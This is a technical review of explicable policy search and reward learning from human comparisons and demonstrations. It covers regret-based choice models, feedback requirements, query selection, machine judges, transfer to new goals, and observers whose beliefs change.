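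A neural network learned how a demonstrator turns rewards into behaviour, and the program then used it to infer the reward from the behaviour. In one version, the network first trained on 7,000 tasks with known rewards. The other version used no known rewards, and the network first learned to imitate an optimal planner, on the assumption that people are roughly competent. The table shows how much reward an agent could earn by pursuing the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum and averaged over all the demonstrators.

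| Assumption about the demonstrator | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

Learning the biases helped on average, but did little for false beliefs about the dynamics. For overconfident and underconfident demonstrators, the version that started from an optimal planner never beat the better of the two fixed assumptions by more than about two percentage points. These false beliefs were also mild, and no demonstrator believed the controls were reversed.

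The network also introduced errors. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning formula recovered 98.1 per cent of the maximum, while the learned planners recovered 86 to 89 per cent. The study dates from 2019, so better networks might well close this gap, but they would not remove the need for a starting assumption.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to EPS. Shah and colleagues also tested how well each version predicted what the demonstrator would do after the walls had moved. The version with no starting assumption made the best predictions, even though it had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted. It correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6 per cent for the same method with a starting assumption.

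### Summed reward or regret

A learner that uses comparisons also has to assume how people choose between segments. The usual assumption is that they add up the reward in each one. Knox and colleagues propose that they judge regret instead. When actions have certain outcomes, this is

regret = value of the first state − (summed reward + value of the last state)

The value of a state is the most reward the agent can still earn from it. A segment has zero regret if every decision in it is the best one available.

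Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car drives towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car is already about to crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose that a crash loses 100 points and a scrape loses 5. The summed rewards are 0 and −5, so the usual model predicts that people prefer the first clip. The first clip's regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100, and the second's is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. The regret model therefore predicts that people prefer the second clip, as most surely would.

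Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from people on Amazon Mechanical Turk who watched a delivery vehicle on a grid. Regret predicted their choices better than summed reward, and the rewards learned with it led to policies that fitted people's interests better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that a third model, in which people judge how much a segment changes the return they can expect, also fits these data better than summed reward. The two better models differ only in how they treat luck, and moves in the delivery task always had the same effect, so the data can't show which is right.

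Regret also has a theoretical advantage. Suppose that a safe action always earns 0 points, while a risky one has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The risky action is better on average, but it would be worse if the win were only 9. People who always pick the segment with more reward rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss third in both cases, so their choices can't show which action is better. People who choose by regret favour the risky action when the win is 11 and the safe one when it is 9. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine which policies are best.

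But the proof assumes that people know the true value of every state, and those values depend on the dynamics. Someone who thinks the car can still brake in time gives the last state of the first clip a value of 0, so both clips have zero regret and she has no preference. Someone who knows the brakes will fail but doesn't mind crashes or scrapes also has no preference. Regret is probably a better description of how people choose, but if they do choose this way, false beliefs can affect choices that would not depend on them if people only added up the rewards they saw.

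In the trial by Shaheen and colleagues, instructions about slippery ground changed people's choices. This result fits regret better than summed reward, but it is not decisive because participants judged plans and had to imagine the results.

Assuming the wrong model of how people choose can also lead to mistaking what a program has learned for a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people choose by regret but the program assumes they choose by summed reward. The program then learns each step's advantage, which is how far the action falls short of the best one available. Unlike a reward for that step alone, the advantage already includes the person's view of everything that follows.

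EPS is less exposed to this error than methods that ask people for preferences. Its surrogate reward u_H is the sum of log T_H and log π_H. For a noisily rational observer, log π_H is roughly the value of the chosen action minus the value of the best one, both under her own model. Its sum over a segment is roughly the negative of the regret she sees there. The formula for "more expected" therefore includes a form of regret, although nobody has tested whether people judge which behaviour is more expected in this way.

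### One surrogate reward for two kinds of observer

EPS does not need to separate beliefs from wishes, because it only has to predict what the observer expects. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the two writers of the Occam's razor paper, makes the same point about scientific theories. If two theories make identical predictions, no data can distinguish them, and either can be used for prediction.

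The difference between a belief and a wish matters when the agent has to decide how to treat a person's expectation. Suppose two people expect a delivery robot to go round a frozen pond and give a crossing the same low probability. One thinks the robot would slip, while the other knows it grips well but wants to keep the ice smooth for skating. Their comparisons can produce the same u_H, in which case the robot makes the same detour for both, and crosses the ice for both if the detour becomes too long. The first person might not mind the crossing once she understood the robot, but the second would have good reason to complain, so no single reconciliation weight λ suits both.

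The supervisor with the two switches is a more worrying case. If she is 99 per cent sure that the robot will press left, an EPS robot with λ at 2.5 will usually press left unless the engineered reward for pressing right is at least 11.5 points higher. The result will surprise her whichever switch the robot presses, so her surprise at the result gives the robot no reason to press right. A cost limit on the unsafe state would prevent the accident, but only if the designer thought to set one.

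A robot could find out more by asking. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a similar ambiguity in demonstrations. A person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table, at varying distances from a laptop. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. In their model, the demonstrations depend only on how much she cares multiplied by how much attention she pays, so they can't reveal either one separately. Their robot picks out the features that vary most, says it is unsure how to handle them and asks for new demonstrations. It recovered the reward significantly better with these targeted questions than with random ones. In a user study with a real robot arm, people also gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than with no guidance or after simply watching the robot.

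An EPS robot could do something similar at the pond by telling the observer that it doesn't slip and then repeating the comparison. If she now expects it to cross, her earlier answer came from a false belief. If she still expects the detour, she probably has another reason for it, though she may just not believe the robot.

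## How much human feedback is needed

The observer at the pond can answer an extra question in a few seconds, but training a surrogate reward from scratch can take hundreds of comparisons. Gong ends the dissertation with a list of open problems, including how many human responses are needed, how often an agent should ask for them, and how to allow for fatigue.

The table shows the feedback that trained each system. It leaves out people who only judged the results.

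| System | Feedback | Amount | Who answered | Model fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rovers | A label for every action | 1,000 to 1,900 samples | A program | Conditional random field, three task labels |
| Block towers | A label for every action | 23 plans, expanded to about 15,000 examples | People (number not reported) | Conditional random field, one task label |
| Simulated car | Plan scores | 159, or about 8 per person | 20 people | Random forest on three distances |
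| Delivery robot | Plan scores | 40 | People, two per plan | Regression on three distances |
| GeReL, coffee robot | Ratings | 7 or 8 per person, 84 to 96 per robot | 12 people per robot | Reward weights and a belief for each person |
| PrefBias, navigation | Comparisons (preferred) | 800 | A program | Two Bayesian neural networks |
| EPS, navigation | Comparisons (more expected) | Not reported | A program | One neural network |
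| EPS, driving | Comparisons (more expected or preferred; accounts differ) | Not reported; one 20-minute task per person | 14 people | One neural network |
| SEPS | None | 0 | Nobody | None; the researchers chose the surrogate reward |
| Expectation alignment | Questions about states | 1.4 to 14.25 on average | A program | None; the program receives the person's model |

The driving study has the only neural network in the table that learned from people, and its number of comparisons is missing. Gong doesn't give the size of any networks either. In the rating study mentioned earlier, people made 8.7 comparisons a minute. At that speed, 14 people could make about 2,400 comparisons in 20 minutes each. The real number was probably much lower, because the task also included instructions and other questions.

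The driving study also pooled everyone's answers, which reduces the work for each person but assumes they all expect the same thing. Two of the 14 participants did not expect the brakes to work well on sleet, so the shared network may have learned an expectation those two did not hold.

At 8.7 comparisons a minute, the 800 comparisons for PrefBias would take one person about an hour and a half. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) suggests that about a hundred is a reasonable number to request, which would take under 12 minutes.

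### The minimum number of answers

Suppose a program has a list of 1,000 equally likely models of what the observer expects, and one of them is right. Each comparison has two possible answers, so a question can at best halve the list. Nine halvings leave about two models and ten leave one, so the program needs at least 10 error-free answers.

Mistakes raise this minimum. If each answer is right with probability p, it carries at most

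1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits

If a person answers each comparison correctly with probability p = 0.8, each answer carries at most 0.28 bits. Picking one model out of 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits, so the program needs at least 36 answers to identify the right model reliably. This minimum assumes ideal questions. If 90 per cent of the remaining models predict the same answer, an error-free reply carries only 0.47 bits on average, rather than 1 bit.

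In the Bradley–Terry model, an observer's answers are less reliable when she finds the two segments closer in probability. If she finds one segment four times as probable as the other, she picks it 80 per cent of the time. If she finds it only one and a half times as probable, she picks it 60 per cent of the time, and her answer carries at most 0.03 bits of information. If every pair were this close, the minimum number of answers needed would rise from 36 to about 340.

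### Why neural networks need more

A neural network is not limited to a list of 1,000 models. Suppose a program divides the area in Gong and Zhang's navigation tasks into 49 squares, with eight directions of travel in each, and has to assign one of four levels of expectedness to each of the 392 combinations of square and direction. If the levels are independent of one another, specifying them all takes 784 bits of information, which requires at least 2,800 answers if 80 per cent of answers are right.

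A network can learn from fewer comparisons because it tends to give similar values to neighbouring squares. This assumption is least reliable at the edge of an ice patch or a pit, where the observer's expectations may change abruptly. Training also wastes information, because each answer concerns the sum of values over a whole segment, and many early answers concern behaviour that the agent later abandons.

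Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, prove bounds for tasks with a finite number of states. Their method works backwards from the last step. In each state it compares the available actions, each followed by the best policy found so far for the remaining steps. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to

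H² × S × A / ε²

where H is the number of steps, S the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the acceptable shortfall from the best possible return, which they scale to at most 1. They also show that in the worst case every method needs a number that grows at least as S × A / ε². Halving the acceptable error therefore quadruples the need. With 49 states, four actions and an ε of 0.1, S × A / ε² is 19,600, but the theory leaves out a constant factor, so this isn't a forecast for any real task. The result also concerns finding the best policy for a hidden reward, which is not quite what EPS does with its comparisons.

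Learning a belief model as well requires more feedback. If 1,000 possible rewards can each go with 1,000 possible beliefs, there are a million combinations. The minimum then doubles to 20 error-free answers, or 72 answers that are right 80 per cent of the time. This assumes that every combination predicts different answers. If two combinations predict the same answers, as with the supervisor's two switches, no number of comparisons can distinguish them.

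In continuous tasks, the belief model is also larger than the reward model. The one-legged robot in Gong's Hopper task has a 14-dimensional state. For every state and action, the belief network outputs 28 numbers, a mean and a standard deviation for each dimension, while the reward network outputs one. Gong concedes that having to learn both models makes GeReL and PrefBias impractical for some real problems.

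### Choosing the pairs

The most common way to reduce the number of human answers needed is to ask about pairs for which the program's prediction is uncertain. Gong's version draws three times as many random pairs as it needs and keeps the most uncertain third. It measures uncertainty either by how close one prediction is to 50–50 or by how much several predictors disagree.

The first measure does not distinguish between two causes of a 50–50 prediction. The program may have learned nothing about the pair, in which case asking is useful, or it may have learned that the observer finds both segments equally likely, in which case her answer is nearly random. Disagreement between predictors is a better sign that the program lacks information, because well-trained predictors should all arrive at 50–50 in the second case.

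In practice the savings are often small. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that elaborate selection rules often do only slightly better than random choice, as PrefBias's own rule did. Part of the reason is that people can't always answer the chosen questions. When *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* moved from simulated answers to real ones, people often saw no difference within the pairs on which the networks disagreed most, so the researchers let people skip pairs and showed them more random ones.

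*SENIOR* (2025) instead selects pairs whose movements differ clearly. This should make answers more reliable, but it could miss the pairs that are important for explicability. For example, a robot may move in much the same way over ice and sand, although the observer expects it to cross only one of them.

Hu and colleagues explain the small savings differently. They trained an agent to cross a square area and recorded which segments PEBBLE selected to show people. Many came from places the current policy no longer visited. Answers about these segments may have improved the reward network overall, but did little to guide the agent's next decisions.

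Their remedy is to choose pairs only from the agent's most recent trajectories, mostly by shrinking the store the program draws from. They also have the agent practise more on recent experience. On simulated walking and manipulation tasks, these changes substantially reduced the feedback needed to reach a given performance. In the walking tasks, results were worse when 20 or 50 per cent of the pairs came from the whole history.

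EPS may need to ask the observer about behaviour that the agent has not adopted, as well as about its recent trajectories. If the windblown drone has already settled on the curve, its recent trajectories contain only curves. The observer can say which curve looks more expected, but the program never learns that she would find a zigzag more expected than any of them.

There is also theoretical work on asking people for fewer comparisons. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) analyses programs that ask only when their uncertainty about a pair is large. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose pairs in batches, using statistical methods for designing informative experiments. They prove guarantees for this approach and report results competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning after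 few comparisons. Batches also let several people answer at once, which shortens the wait even if the number of comparisons stays the same.

### Getting more from each answer

Like PEBBLE, EPS recalculates the reward of stored steps, so a new answer immediately affects what the agent learns from old experience. This mainly reduces how much the agent has to practise, and only indirectly reduces how many answers it needs. Unlike PEBBLE, the published EPS algorithm has no exploration phase before the first question.

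Hu and colleagues also describe a method that treats the network's own confident predictions as extra answers and shortens labelled segments to create new examples. Neither step adds information about the person. Shortening is also risky when people are judging whether behaviour is expected, since a segment may look unexpected only because of one swerve, which the shortened version may leave out.

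A correction can supply several comparisons. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), Wang and Fitzgerald used 876 corrections from 120 people, about seven each. For each correction, a person watching a robot stopped it and redirected it. Wang and Fitzgerald matched 30 points along the corrected path with 30 along the robot's planned path, and assumed that the person preferred the corrected path at each point. They also compared moments before the intervention, assuming that the behaviour had been getting worse. The first kind of comparison was better for inferring the person's goal, and the second worked well for forecasting corrections.

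Thirty comparisons derived from one correction provide less information than thirty separate answers, because they all come from one decision. But the approach could suit explicability well. An observer could press a button whenever a robot surprises her, which takes less effort than judging pairs and records when the surprise happened. If she doesn't press it, she might not be paying attention, so the lack of a press would be weak evidence that she expected what she saw.

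### Starting from what is already known

The clearest reported reduction in feedback comes from giving the program a good initial guess at the reward, called a prior. *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2022) reports that a method with a prior needed 40 comparisons where PEBBLE needed 96. Neither method learned to reach the goal when the segments were only three or five steps long.

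*Residual Reward Models* (2025) starts from a rough reward written in advance and learns a correction to it. Five volunteers compared clips of a simulated robot learning to open a window, making 400 comparisons in total, or 20 for every 10,000 training steps. With this much feedback, the method learned faster than PEBBLE and succeeded more often. But the volunteers could also see each clip's total reward. They were supposed to treat it only as a rough reference, but it may have made their answers more consistent.

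The same idea could work for EPS. The program could start by assuming that the observer expects the agent's own best behaviour, and use her answers to learn where she expects something else. If she is wrong only about the ice, most of the surrogate reward would already be roughly right. With too few answers about the ice, however, the program would keep assuming that she expects the robot to cross it.

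*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* takes its starting guess from related tasks. Its researchers trained robot manipulation policies with real human feedback. PEBBLE, the method they compared against, could not solve the window-closing task at all.

Another approach is to describe behaviour with fewer numbers. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) had 25 people design signals for a small household robot by browsing a library of 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements. A program recorded which options each person tried and which they ignored on each screen, then trained a network to place the tried options close together and away from the ignored ones. The resulting features captured what people cared about in fewer dimensions than features learned from the signals alone. When 42 other people ranked signals,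 the program needed fewer interactions to learn their preferences. Collecting the browsing data took no extra work from the first group, since they had to look through the options anyway.

If observers fall into a few known types, a program only has to work out which type an observer is. Telling eight types apart would take at least three error-free answers. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) compares this approach with using reinforcement learning to discover which questions to ask. Reinforcement learning is wasteful here because it treats a user's answers as inputs and learns only from one score at the end of each round of questions. To use the first approach for explicability, someone would first have to find out what types of observer exist.

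### Minutes instead of answers

Counting answers can be misleading, because some kinds take longer than others. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compared methods by the total time people spent giving feedback. Each comparison took longer than a simple label, but after 20 minutes of feedback, agents trained on comparisons performed considerably better than those trained on labels. The clips people judged came from a learned simulator, so the agent did not have to carry out each behaviour in its real environment first.

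Comparisons alone had no obvious effect on safety, measured by how often the agent went onto the grass. After 40 minutes, only the method that also used people's justifications stood out. For explicability, a short reason such as "I thought it would slip" might be worth the extra seconds, because it shows directly whether the person's answer reflects a belief or a wish.

People could also rank several clips instead of comparing two. Four clips have 24 possible orders, so an error-free ranking carries up to 4.6 bits, while a comparison carries at most one. *Beyond Labels* (2026) found that rankings and choices of the best example needed fewer samples than ordinary labels, and that accounting for the effort each question takes saved time. However, it tested this on classifying the sentiment of words, which people can read at a glance. Four robot clips take much longer to watch and remember,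 so the saving could be smaller. The paper also assumes that answers do not influence one another, and notes that this may not hold when people are tired.

### Biased ratings and biased comparisons

Whether comparisons are better than ratings also depends on how people's judgements are biased. In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) study this for tasks with a single choice and no later consequences. A program has to find the best choice in each situation from a fixed set of human judgements.

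In Ji and colleagues' model, a rating can distort the true reward and add noise that depends on that reward. For example, if a person's average rating is the square of the true reward, rewards of 0.3 and 0.9 get average ratings of 0.09 and 0.81, so the poor option looks worse than it is. They find that comparisons have a better guarantee than ratings when the ratings are extremely biased, but the provable advantage disappears if they assume an equally strong bias in the comparisons. They conclude that comparisons work well in practice probably because people make them with less bias and uncertainty, but this is a claim about people that they can't test with the theory.

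Their rating model also assumes that a better option never gets a lower average rating than a worse one. This rules out the false beliefs that GeReL and PrefBias are meant to correct, since those can reverse the order of a person's ratings. The assumption suits EPS better because false beliefs don't count as errors in EPS, so the remaining bias is mostly in how people use the rating scale.

### Machines as stand-in judges

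A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, could make the comparisons instead of a person. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) describes a method that gives such a model a written goal and two images of an agent at work, and asks which image is closer to the goal. The method then trains a reward network on the answers, much as Christiano and colleagues did with human answers. This removes the human labelling, so more answers require only computing time.

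But the question is about progress towards a goal, while explicability depends on what a particular observer expects. Asking the model which flight looks more expected would not be enough. If the prompt mentions the wind, the model may choose the curve, although the drone's observer thinks the air is calm. If the prompt omits the wind, the model's answer may match hers, but only because the researcher already knew what to leave out. The model needs a description of the observer's beliefs to imitate her, and EPS uses comparisons because nobody has that description.

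More machine answers would not correct a model built on the false assumption that the observer knows about the ice, because it would make the same error every time. A designer could check for such errors by asking real observers about some of the same pairs. With 100 pairs and 80 per cent agreement, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. However, the choice of pairs matters more than their number. If only 5 per cent of the pairs involve ice, a model that gets all of them wrong can still match the observer's answers 95 per cent of the time.

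## Whether learned explicability carries over to new tasks

Eight hundred comparisons would be more useful if the agent could reuse what it learned from them on new tasks. A delivery robot may get ten new addresses a day, and nobody will watch another hour of clips for each one. Whether explicable policy search (EPS) has to start again depends on what has changed. Its surrogate reward u_H is the sum of log T_H, which reflects the observer's belief about the dynamics, and log π_H, which reflects the policy she expects. A change can make one of these terms out of date without affecting the other.

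| What changes | Belief part, log T_H | Expected-policy part, log π_H |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Still valid | Still valid |
| The true dynamics | Still valid until she notices | Still valid until she notices |
| The goal | Still valid | Out of date |
| The observer | Possibly wrong | Possibly wrong |

The table describes an exact u_H. A network fitted to a limited number of comparisons can do worse.

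### A new start or new dynamics

An observer who knows the goal can form an expectation from any state, so a new starting state gives her no reason to change her mind. But EPS draws the pairs she compares from the agent's own trajectories, and in Gong and Zhang's navigation tasks these all begin in the upper left corner. If the robot started in the lower right, the network would have to extrapolate to places the observer may never have judged. Varying the start during training should mostly solve this, though it would probably take more comparisons.

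Suppose someone fits the robot with better tyres without the observer knowing. Her expectations and the exact u_H stay the same, so the agent only has to re-estimate the true dynamics and retrain its policy.

The network in EPS loses part of this advantage because its only inputs are the state and the action, so it has to average over the outcomes that occurred in training. In the earlier example, the observer gives an action's two outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. When the true probabilities were equal, the average of log T_H was −1.20. If the new tyres change them to 0.9 and 0.1, the observer's belief becomes correct and the average should rise to −0.33, which the environment entropy cancels. But a network that learned the old average still outputs −1.20, so the agent keeps a penalty of about 0.9 even though the observer is no longer mistaken.

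Ordinary learned rewards can fail much more badly under new dynamics, because a reward may fit the old behaviour for the wrong reason. Suppose a robot learns to cross a room divided by a wall with a gap at the left end. Its good runs fit a reward for arriving, but they also fit a reward for every step towards the left. If the gap moves to the right end, the first reward still works, but the second leads the robot to a solid part of the wall. Fu, Luo and Levine demonstrated this kind of failure in 2018, using a maze whose wall moved and a simulated ant that lost the use of two legs. To prevent it, they made the learned reward depend on the state alone, so that it could favour a place but not a direction of travel.

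This remedy suits EPS rather badly, because an expected policy is largely about direction. A reward for states could record that the observer expects the robot on the sandy road, but not that she expects it to drive along the road instead of up and down. EPS also needs the remedy less. Its log π_H includes the observer's view of which way leads to the goal, but she formed that view from her own picture of the room, so moving the real gap makes log π_H wrong only once she finds out.

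### A goal on the other side

A new goal is a bigger problem. Suppose a robot is in a corridor with its goal at the right-hand end, and the observer expects each move to be "right" with probability 0.9 and "left" with probability 0.1. The surrogate then scores each step right higher than a step left by log 0.9 − log 0.1, or 2.2. If the goal is now ten steps to the robot's left and the observer knows this, she expects the robot to go left. But the old surrogate scores ten steps left 22 lower than ten steps right, a penalty of 22λ.

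With λ at 2.5, that is a penalty of 55 points. A robot that earns 100 points at the goal, as in the navigation tasks, would probably still go left. If the goal were 19 steps away, the penalty would exceed the reward for reaching it. An up-to-date surrogate would favour ten steps to the left by 22, so the old one is off by 44. With the old surrogate, raising λ makes the agent less explicable, which is the opposite of its purpose.

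The belief part still applies to a new task. If the observer thinks the robot slips on ice, she thinks so wherever it is going. But the network learned only the sum of the two parts from the comparisons, and the program can't remove the outdated part unless one of them is known separately.

A program that had learned T_H separately could combine it with a reward for the new goal and plan in the world as the observer imagines it. This would give the new expected policy without asking the observer anything. The distance method of Kulkarni and colleagues already computes new expected plans for every start and goal, but it uses a handwritten model of the observer.

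Learning T_H from feedback takes more answers at the outset. In the earlier example with lists of 1,000 models, a program needed at least 36 answers to identify one model and 72 to identify a reward and a belief. If every new goal takes another 36 answers for a new surrogate, and none for a belief that the program can reuse, the two approaches will have used the same number of answers by the second goal. These figures are minimums for a very small problem. In continuous tasks the belief is much larger than the surrogate, so it could take far more goals for the totals to match.

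Misjudging which of a person's expectations come from her beliefs and which from her wishes is also harmless in the old task but not in the next one. Suppose the supervisor has the two switches confused, and the learner has wrongly concluded that she wants the unsafe state. If the robot's next job is to enter the unsafe state on purpose, to test an alarm, she will expect it to press right, while the learner will predict left.

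The same example suggests that having several goals could help the learner. One answer about the alarm test would show that she has the switches confused, because this time the learner knows what the robot is supposed to achieve. An agent that often changes jobs has the most use for a separate belief model, and its observer's answers are also the most informative for learning one.

### Inputs that move with the goal

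There may be an easier way to handle simple cases. If the network's input describes an action as "towards the goal" instead of "right", each step towards the goal keeps its advantage of 2.2 wherever the goal is. This works as long as the observer expects a direct path. It is less reliable around an ice patch, where the path she expects depends on the length of the detour, which changes with the goal.

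Learned rewards can carry over well when their inputs describe the right things. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a method whose reward is a weighted sum of features such as the distance to a laptop. If a person types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds the laptop to the features, broadens it to all electronics and removes features that don't matter, such as the distance to a bowl. FLEX then learns the weights from demonstrations.

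The researchers tested the rewards with new random positions for the start, the goal and the objects. They scored the results from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 across seven kinds of error in the original features, while three simpler editing methods scored between 0.43 and 1.00. When the only error was a feature that was too narrow, FLEX scored 0.91 and the others scored between 0.59 and 0.72.

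These results suggest that choosing better inputs could help, but the rewards describe what a person wants, and the robot plans its own route. The route an observer expects also depends on what they think will happen along it. FLEX also relies on a language model's common sense, which, according to the paper, breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. One person's false belief about a particular robot could easily be just as hard to guess.

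Another approach is to train on several goals from the start. Hejna and Sadigh's 2022 few-shot method started with a reward learned from related tasks, then adapted it to the new task using a small number of new comparisons. An EPS network could similarly take the goal as an input, learn from comparisons about many goals, and then adapt to each new goal using a few more comparisons.

Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, trained a network of this general type to predict how people themselves move. Participants steered a marker across a grid of 64 squares to an assigned goal while an AI player moved on the same grid. The researchers trained the network on about 136,000 moves by 152 people. It correctly predicted 79 per cent of other people's moves, compared with 45 per cent for a model that assumed people take the shortest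 path. In a later experiment, where people chose their own goals and played with different AI partners, the network's accuracy was 73 per cent.

How people move may be related to how they expect a machine to move, though the two are not the same. Yu and colleagues also trained AI players to reveal their goals, which is here called legibility. Observers guessed the goals best when the training assumed that they would interpret the AI's moves as if a person had made them, and less well when it assumed that they expected perfectly efficient moves. If people expect machines to act somewhat like people, recordings of human behaviour could provide a first estimate of π_H for many goals. The estimate would be rough, since people's guesses about randomly chosen paths were often close to chance.

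### Tests of new goals so far

Gong and Zhang write that EPS can generate "novel behaviors that are unseen in the training scenarios". They mean paths such as the detour round the pit, which neither the task-only agent nor the observer's model would produce. That path was new, but the task was the one used in training, with the same start, goal and pit.

The driving study did not test whether a surrogate learned on one road works on another. The comparisons and the final ratings both concerned a sleety road, and the ordinary road appeared only in the demonstration before training. The car's task was also the same throughout.

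No study of explicable policy search appears to have tested a surrogate on a new goal. Safe explicable policy search (SEPS) provides no evidence on this, because its surrogates were not learned. The limits in SEPS would stop an outdated surrogate from ruining the task, but the agent would still use that surrogate to choose among the acceptable policies.

The closest evidence comes from the block towers of Zhang and colleagues, since some of the test towers were taller than any in training. The paper reports only a single average for all eight towers, so it is not clear how the taller ones did, but an average of 97.3 per cent leaves little room for a serious failure. A taller tower is a fairly small change, though, because it needs more of the same actions. Actions that make sense for a tower of three still make sense for a tower of five, whereas moving right stops making sense when the goal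 moves to the left.

The simulated rovers faced more varied tasks, with the rover, its resources, its storage areas and its observation sites placed at random in each problem. Training used up to three hidden errands and testing up to six, and prediction accuracy hardly depended on the number. However, a program labelled the actions by a fixed rule based mostly on whether an action shortened the remaining plan. The results therefore show that a model can learn such a rule across many goals, but not that people follow one.

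### Someone else's expectations

Both parts of u_H may be wrong for a new observer. The driving study is the only EPS experiment with new observers, and their high ratings may reflect shared tastes more than shared expectations.

Pooling people's answers can also produce a surrogate that suits nobody. Suppose half of the observers expect a robot to cross the ice and choose that clip 90 per cent of the time, while the other half choose the detour clip just as often. Overall, each clip is chosen half the time, so the network gives the two equal scores, as it would if nobody had strong expectations. Asking people a short question about the ice would sort them into the two groups, and each group could then have its own surrogate.

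A new robot can also require a new surrogate, even for the same person and errand. In the coffee study, people thought a humanoid was more likely to spill than a wheeled robot, so a surrogate learned with one might not fit the other.

### Observers who learn by watching

An observer's expectations can also change while she watches. Hanni and Zhang account for this in a method they call active explicable planning. The designer lists the features of the robot that the observer might misunderstand. Four such features give 16 (2⁴) possible models of the robot, and the planner keeps a probability for each one. At every step, the planner works as follows.

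1. For each model, it finds the plans from the current state that cost only slightly more than the best one, and gives cheaper plans a higher probability.
2. It adds up the probabilities of the plans that begin with the robot's next action, and weights the result by how probable the model is. The total is the score for that step.
3. It then raises the probability of the models that would have led her to expect that action, because she has now seen the robot do it.

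A plan's score is the average over its steps. The planner maximises this score minus a weight times the plan's cost.

Suppose that an observer is 80 per cent sure that heat doesn't harm the robot and 20 per cent sure that it does. She expects a detour round a fire with probability 0.1 if heat is harmless and 0.9 if it is harmful. The first detour therefore scores 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.26. By Bayes' rule, seeing it makes her 69 per cent sure that heat harms the robot, so a second detour scores 0.65. (Hanni and Zhang's update is a little more complicated.) A fixed surrogate would give both detours the same score.

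They tested the update on ten simulated block-stacking problems with different starts and goals, carrying the observer's belief from each problem to the next. The probability the observer gave to the true model rose gradually. The belief could carry over because it was about what the robot can do, not which way it should go. But the simulated observer learned by the planner's own rule, so the test can't show whether people learn that way. On four further problems, the active plans had a total cost of 26, the same as the optimal plans, while plans for an observer who never learns had a total cost of 32.

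In a study with 60 people, a taxi had to collect four guests, and distant guests paid double. Participants assumed that traffic was light because the researchers had told them it was early morning, but traffic was actually heavy. Each participant saw one of three schedules, one guest at a time, and estimated the traffic after each step.

| Schedule | Payoff | Score from the planner's formula |
|---|---|---|
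| Optimal | 5.2 | 0.123 |
| Explicable, fixed belief | −2.4 | 0.161 |
| Active explicable | 4.2 | 0.143 |

People who saw the active schedule came to believe that traffic was heavy. Those who saw the optimal schedule gave mixed answers, perhaps because the taxi seemed to alternate between near and distant guests. Those who saw the fixed-belief schedule, which collected all four distant guests, still believed that traffic was light.

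That last result matters for EPS because Gong and Zhang assume that the observer's belief does not change. An agent that does what she expects gives her little reason to change it, so the assumption may be partly self-fulfilling, though she stays misinformed. The assumption fails when EPS produces behaviour that goes against her expectations. After watching the robot cross the ice safely a few times, she may stop expecting it to slip and start expecting it to cross, which would make both parts of the surrogate out of date.

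The taxi study is weaker evidence that people find active plans explicable. Its explicability scores come from the planner's formula, and nobody asked participants how expected each pick-up was. Participants reported a lower workload with the active schedule than with the optimal one (p = 0.016). The difference in workload between the active and fixed-belief schedules was less certain (p = 0.064).

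Giving feedback can also change the person who gives it. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, had 150 people teach a virtual robot to solve a puzzle by showing it sets of coloured shapes. Before each of up to 25 examples, people typed what they meant to teach. One group then received a score for how well this matched what the robot had learned. These people taught it 80.9 per cent of the concepts, compared with 73.4 per cent for people who heard only whether it had learned anything and 68.3 per cent for people who received no such feedback. (The difference between the first two groups was only just significant, in a one-sided test.)

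Yet the first group did not feel that they understood the robot any better. They rated whether they had a correct mental model of how it learns on a scale of 1 to 5, and averaged 2.06, compared with 2.24 and 2.28 in the other groups. The study looked at beliefs about how a robot learns, not how it moves, but it suggests that asking people what they believe may not reveal every change that affects their feedback.

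People can adapt their teaching even when a robot only appears to learn. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of them, the robot learned nothing, but its gaze or scripted responses made it seem to be learning, and people exaggerated their movements or changed their timing to help it. The review takes its studies from a single reference list, so it can't show how common this is.

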